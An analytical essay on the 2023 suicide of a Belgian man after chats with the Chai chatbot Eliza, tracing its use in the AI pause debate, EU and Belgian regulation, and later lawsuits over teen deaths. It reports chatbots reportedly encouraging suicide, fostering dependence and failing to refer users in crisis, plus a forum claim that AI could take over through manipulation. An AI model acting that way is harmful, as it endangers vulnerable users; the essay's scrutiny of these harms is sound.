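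However, he expected chatbots to have a larger effect on society through large-scale cybercrime, disruption to employment and misinformation that undermines democracy. At the end of the essay, he asked readers who shared his concerns to sign the Belgian open letter. He defended the pause letter on other grounds in *The Open Letter Controversy*, where he argued that people should judge the letter by its text, not its sponsor, and that many signatories were at least as worried about short-term risks as about long-term ones.

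### How the press and LessWrong paired the two stories

News reports tended to connect the death and the pause letter by timing alone. Fox News ended its report on Pierre by saying that the incident "comes amid" thousands of experts calling for a pause on AI research, although the institute had ruled out a pause on all research. The magazine Document Journal wrote that the suicide came "in the wake of" the calls for a halt, but Pierre died before the letter appeared. The magazine also described GPT-J as an alternative to GPT-4, a model about two years newer, which made Eliza seem much closer to the systems the letter was about. Neither report explained how a pause would have affected an app like Chai.

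The LessWrong discussion of De Standaard's article did not mention the pause letter, but some commenters raised the fear behind it. One called the death a sign of things to come and believed that an AI could take over the world just by manipulating people. Nothing in the published extract suggests that Eliza had such a plan, but the case gives some support to a narrower claim, that a model can gain influence over a vulnerable person without being especially capable.

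Both the death and the letter came up in a separate forum post, a translation of Verheyden's article, which mentions the letter's spread around the world. The translator confirmed in brackets that this was the Future of Life Institute's letter, but did not argue for a pause. He wanted to know how much time had passed between the chatbot's messages and the death, and advised against attributing the suicide entirely to AI.

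### The "Stochastic Parrots" statement

Some of the pause letter's best-known critics did not mention Pierre's death in their reply either. On 31 March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the letter in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The title refers to their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which the pause letter cites. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the harms listed in the statement: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

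The omission is a little surprising, because other parts of the statement fit the case closely. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, the four warn that describing AI in human terms "deceives people into thinking that there is a sentient being" behind the text, and insist that the builders are accountable. They may not have known of the death, which La Libre had reported only three days before the statement. Vice's report on Pierre quotes Bender, but she was answering a question about Koko, a mental health non-profit that had tested an AI chatbot on people seeking counselling.

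Marcus thought the four had missed a chance to oppose "even more powerful versions of systems that have already proven problematic". He agreed that the exploitative practices they described were a legitimate concern, but objected to their calling these "the focus" rather than "a focus". He compared the quarrel to cancer researchers belittling people who work on car safety.

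## The death as an example of harm AI already causes

Present-day harm is harm that AI systems now in use have already caused or contributed to. A near-term risk is harm that the same systems, or ones about to be released, could cause but have not yet caused. Speakers often fail to distinguish the two. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the record of a US hearing held on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal lists disinformation, housing discrimination and voice cloning as harms that "we've seen". A few minutes later he urges Congress to act "before the threats and the risks become real".

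Pierre's death is a present-day harm only if Eliza contributed to it, which is plausible but unproven. The replies that De Standaard's reporters received are easier to classify, as a near-term risk to any user in crisis. If the dependence that Claire described counts as harm in itself, that harm occurred whether or not it led to Pierre's death. People who cited the case drew on all three and seldom made clear which they meant.

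### How strongly people worded it

Belga News Agency reported that Mathieu Michel, the Belgian state secretary for digitalisation, spoke to the family and called the death "a serious precedent that must be taken very seriously". The word "precedent" implies that more such deaths will follow. Michel was more guarded about the cause, and wanted to identify the responsibilities that "may have led to this type of event". He added that technology must not let "content publishers" escape their responsibilities. That term suits a newspaper better than Chai, because nobody at Chai chose Eliza's words, but the company could have screened the replies before users saw them.

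Pierre Dewitte went further when he told Le Soir that emotional dependence had led Pierre to suicide. In a later essay, *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, he argues that the companies' business model often aims at "maximising emotional engagement and hence dependency". Chai's own research supports him on engagement. So does the app's public ranking of its most popular chatbots, which Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023) describe in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* as based on user engagement and average conversation length. People who built characters for the app therefore had a reason to keep users talking but no comparable reason to make the characters safe.

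Gary Marcus testified at the Senate hearing alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. He said that an open-source language model "seems to have played a role" in somebody's suicide, which fairly summarizes the evidence and is as cautious as his essay from the month before. He was less careful when he presented the death as an example of poor medical advice and called Pierre "the patient". Chai did not market the app for mental health, and no published evidence shows that Pierre asked Eliza for treatment. Marcus also said that the model never referred Pierre to human help. The published extract contains no referral, but most of the log is unpublished.

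The three witnesses' proposals would have affected Chai differently. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before their wide release, in something like a clinical trial, which would probably have exposed Eliza's replies. Altman suggested licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities", which GPT-J was unlikely to have reached. Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Her rules would have applied to Chai if lawmakers had counted companionship among the risky uses.

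The firmest wording is in Safe AI Companion Collective's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), which states that interaction with the chatbot "contributed to a suicide". The collective (SAICC) made the complaint under Belgian consumer law and emailed it on 3 June 2023 to the consumer contact point of the FPS Economy, the Belgian economics ministry. Its *About us* page names four members, De Ketelaere, Dewitte, Nathalie Smuha and the privacy expert Thomas Ghys. The first three had also written the Belgian open letter with two colleagues. De Ketelaere had read the log, but the complaint relies on press reports for its claim about the suicide and misdates them by more than a week, to the week of 6 April.

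The Safe AI Companion Collective did not need so strong a claim, because Belgian law requires a product to be reasonably safe in normal or foreseeable use, and a product can fail that test before anyone has died. In its complaint, the collective argues that Chai advertised its chatbots as friends, gave no adequate warning of what they might write, and did nothing effective to keep out minors. It asks the ministry to investigate and to consider measures against the company. Dewitte and De Ketelaere had already sent their separate privacy complaint to the Belgian data protection authority on 15 April. The collective's website lists both complaints but no outcome for either.

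### The gap in the law

The case has been most useful in an argument about regulation. Chai sold its chatbots as friends and trained them to hold users' attention, and no rule required it to build in a safeguard for suicidal users. The collective's complaint, however, depends on the view that a general duty of safety already applied. The collective concedes that there was no Belgian or international safety standard for AI chatbots, and relies instead on the European Commission's 2004 guidelines on dangerous consumer products and its 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. Chai was arguably under a duty of safety, but nobody had specified what that duty required of a chatbot.

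Medical law did not fill the gap, because EU rules treat software as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Krook explains that the rules exclude software for lifestyle and wellbeing, so a company can offer comfort to anxious or lonely people without being covered, as long as it does not promise treatment.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, after Pierre's death, but Krook asks how it would apply to a case like his. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, leading them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causing significant harm. Krook calls the Eliza case "an almost textbook example of AI manipulation", but his legal analysis is much more doubtful. One obstacle is intent, because Chai wanted its users' attention and a user's death does not serve that aim. Krook thinks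 that foreseeability could take the place of intent, and that the publicity about Eliza has made such harm foreseeable. If he is right, Michel's word "precedent" would be apt, because the case could help a later claimant even if nobody ever establishes what the chatbot did to Pierre.

Causation is a harder obstacle. Showing that the user made a decision they "would not otherwise have taken" would mean showing that Pierre would have lived without Eliza. This is the strongest of the claims about the chatbot, and the public evidence does not establish it. Krook relied partly on a parliamentary draft, and the adopted text is somewhat wider, since it also covers techniques that distort behaviour, whatever their objective, and harm that is reasonably likely to follow. But it keeps the word "purposefully" and the condition about the user's decision.

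Krook also notes that nobody brought a criminal or civil case over the death, possibly because the evidence was too weak or because Claire wanted to protect her children's privacy. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases. But according to Krook, a claimant would still have had to prove that the system's output caused the damage, which is in doubt here.

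Apart from the ban, the Act requires little of companion apps. Henry Fraser, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in 2024 that the EU does not class them as high-risk, so their providers essentially need only tell users that they are talking to an AI. (This duty is Article 50 of the adopted Act. Krook cites it by its draft number, Article 52.) Disclosure would have made no difference to Pierre, who told Claire himself that Eliza was a chatbot. It may even backfire. Krook cites a Meta-funded study in which people trusted an application more after seeing a notice that it used AI.

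Dewitte noticed another gap in the draft Act. The European Parliament wanted developers of foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products, to assess and reduce their risks. A company that adapted such a model for companionship would have had no such duty. In Pierre's case, the duty would have applied to EleutherAI but not to Chai, although Chai had made the chatbots more emotional. The adopted Act keeps the duty to assess and reduce serious risks only for the most powerful general-purpose models, which are far more powerful than GPT-J.

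Privacy law has had more effect so far. Italy's data protection authority stopped Replika, a rival companion app, from processing Italian users' data in February 2023, before Pierre's death became public. OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026) records a €158,000 fine on the company behind another such app. An authority can take these steps without proving that a chatbot contributed to anyone's death. But both decisions dealt largely with children and personal data, and Pierre was an adult. Dewitte complains that regulators have settled for one-off fixes instead of making companies assess the risks before release.

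Chai's later record supports that complaint. In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required four companion services to explain how they had protected children in the previous three months. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* report that when Chai detected references to self-harm in users' messages, it did not direct those users to help. Instead, a separate model told them that what they had written was inappropriate. So in Australia at least, Chai was not showing the kind of crisis message it had rushed out two and a half years earlier, in March 2023. Chai has since told the regulator that it has made or planned changes, including redirecting messages linked to certain harms in real time. The finding is better evidence for binding rules than Pierre's death is, because it comes from the company's own answers and involves no dispute about cause.

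### One contested case, and the novels before it

Sceptics can fairly object that one contested death of a Chai user is weak evidence of harm. Chai claimed five million users, and some people in a group of that size will die by suicide in any year even if the app has no effect on them. But the content of the extract and Eliza's place in Pierre's reasons for dying make his case more than a coincidence. Still, a single case cannot show how often such harm occurs. Fraser suggests that the reported deaths may be only a small part of the problem, though he admits that there is no way of knowing how many people are in harmful relationships with chatbots.

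This objection is a serious problem for anyone who cites Pierre's death as proof that AI is already killing people. It matters much less to the demand for a safeguard, because the newspaper's test and the Australian findings support that demand independently of his case.

Another objection, based on a comparison with Goethe's *Werther* by a reader of Marcus's essay, is that people have blamed novels for suicides too, and societies did not respond by regulating them as dangerous products. In *Overleeft de psychiater generatieve AI?* (2026), an editorial in the journal Tijdschrift voor Psychiatrie, the Dutch psychiatrist Rien Van accepts that books can be dangerous, citing Werther and Don Quixote, who lost his mind reading romances of chivalry. The great difference, he writes, is that books and films do not respond. A chatbot's answers carry authority and are addressed to one person, so a vulnerable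 reader may find intentions or hidden messages in them more quickly, and the chatbot may go along with a delusion.

Van makes this point about delusions, just before he turns to suicide, and does not mention the Belgian case. The point still fits Pierre, although a book did play a part in his case, since the hidden message he reported was in a Bible verse. But he took the verse for a sign from Eliza and could go back to Eliza to talk about it, which no reader of Werther could do with Goethe's hero.

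Van's editorial also cites recent randomised trials in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders about as well as traditional therapies did, which is a reason not to draw too broad a lesson from the death. Chatbots also differ widely in how they respond to signs of suicidal intent. The harm is therefore not inherent to chatbots, and a company can be asked to improve its product without being asked to withdraw it.

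The fullest treatment of the comparison is *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by Voinea, Register and colleagues, in the philosophy journal Topoi. It treats talking to a chatbot as a game of make-believe, in which the text, like a child's toy stethoscope, prompts the user to imagine something they know is not real. A novel's author fixes what is true in the story, and the reader can neither change it nor warn the characters, whereas a chatbot story is built from both the user's messages and the software's output. A company therefore has less control over the story than a video game's makers do, but it chooses the chatbot's initial personality, can put topics off limits, and can monitor conversations and correct the product after release. The paper concludes that companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms even though they cannot control every output.

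This is a good answer to the comparison with novels, because Goethe could not revise a copy that somebody was already reading. The account of make-believe fits the users the paper quotes, such as a woman who says she does not believe her chatbot boyfriend is real, but it fits Pierre less well. According to Claire, he offered his life if Eliza would save humanity, which is hard to read as pretending. Even if he had stopped pretending, Chai's defence would be no stronger, because Voinea and colleagues also hold companies responsible for designing chatbots that blur the line between fiction and reality.

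### After the later deaths reached the courts

For more than a year, Pierre's death was the one people cited to show what a chatbot might do to a vulnerable user. That changed in October 2024, when the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, sued Character.AI. Her son had taken his own life after becoming deeply attached to a character on its platform. Fraser's article the following week was mostly about Setzer and mentioned Pierre briefly, as proof that Setzer's death was not the first of its kind.

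In 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Altman. Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) reports their allegations that ChatGPT isolated their son and guided him towards his death, and that the company put speed and market share ahead of young people's safety. His father repeated the charge before a Senate panel on 16 September. The Gavalas suit, over the death of another user, was filed against Google in 2026.

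All of these are allegations, and neither a lawsuit nor a newspaper interview establishes a cause. But the evidence is easier to examine than in Pierre's case. The families have given their names, and Setzer's mother included transcripts in her complaint. The companies have to respond, and a court can demand the kind of records that no outsider has seen in Pierre's case. These lawsuits are now stronger examples than his for arguing that chatbots already do serious harm.

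His case has therefore become the first item in a list. Voinea and colleagues open with it, in one sentence that cites Vice, then turn to Setzer and to a man whose chatbot encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. They write that Pierre took his life after Eliza "encouraged him to do so", without "reportedly" or any mention that the cause is disputed. They do quote the view that such blame is "a moral panic based on shaky evidence", from a news report about the Setzer case. Marcus had the same facts about Pierre, but no later deaths to cite, when he told the Senate only that a model "seems to have played a role". Nobody has published new evidence about Pierre that would explain the firmer wording.

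The later cases have also changed which remedies people discuss. Setzer and Raine were minors, and much of the argument since has been about children. This focus is reasonable, since The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* cites two studies in which nearly one in three teenagers used chatbot platforms for social interaction and relationships. But an age check, the remedy that regulators now press for hardest, would not have stopped Pierre, an adult, from using the chatbot. Fraser's proposals would cover adults too. He wants companion chatbots classed as high-risk and regulators given the power to take harmful systems off the market. In November 2026, with mandatory rules on the way in Australia, he warned that they might still leave people unprotected from known harms that are already widespread.

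People whose main concern is future AI also cite these deaths. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans, has called Raine's death a warning. According to Digital Watch's *Mental health concerns over chatbots fuel AI regulation calls*, he reasons that companies try to make chatbots helpful and safe, yet the chatbots behave in harmful ways that nobody intended, and the same unpredictability could be catastrophic in a superintelligent system. He wants an international treaty to stop the race towards such systems. Raine's case suits this argument better than Pierre's would, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid harmful replies, whereas Chai had trained its chatbots mainly to be engaging. Soares still has to infer a great deal about superintelligent systems from the behaviour of chatbots, and Yann LeCun,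 then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea of an existential threat altogether.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 work with Florida on companion apps is meant to help people who use the apps now, and it would be worth doing even if superintelligence never arrived.
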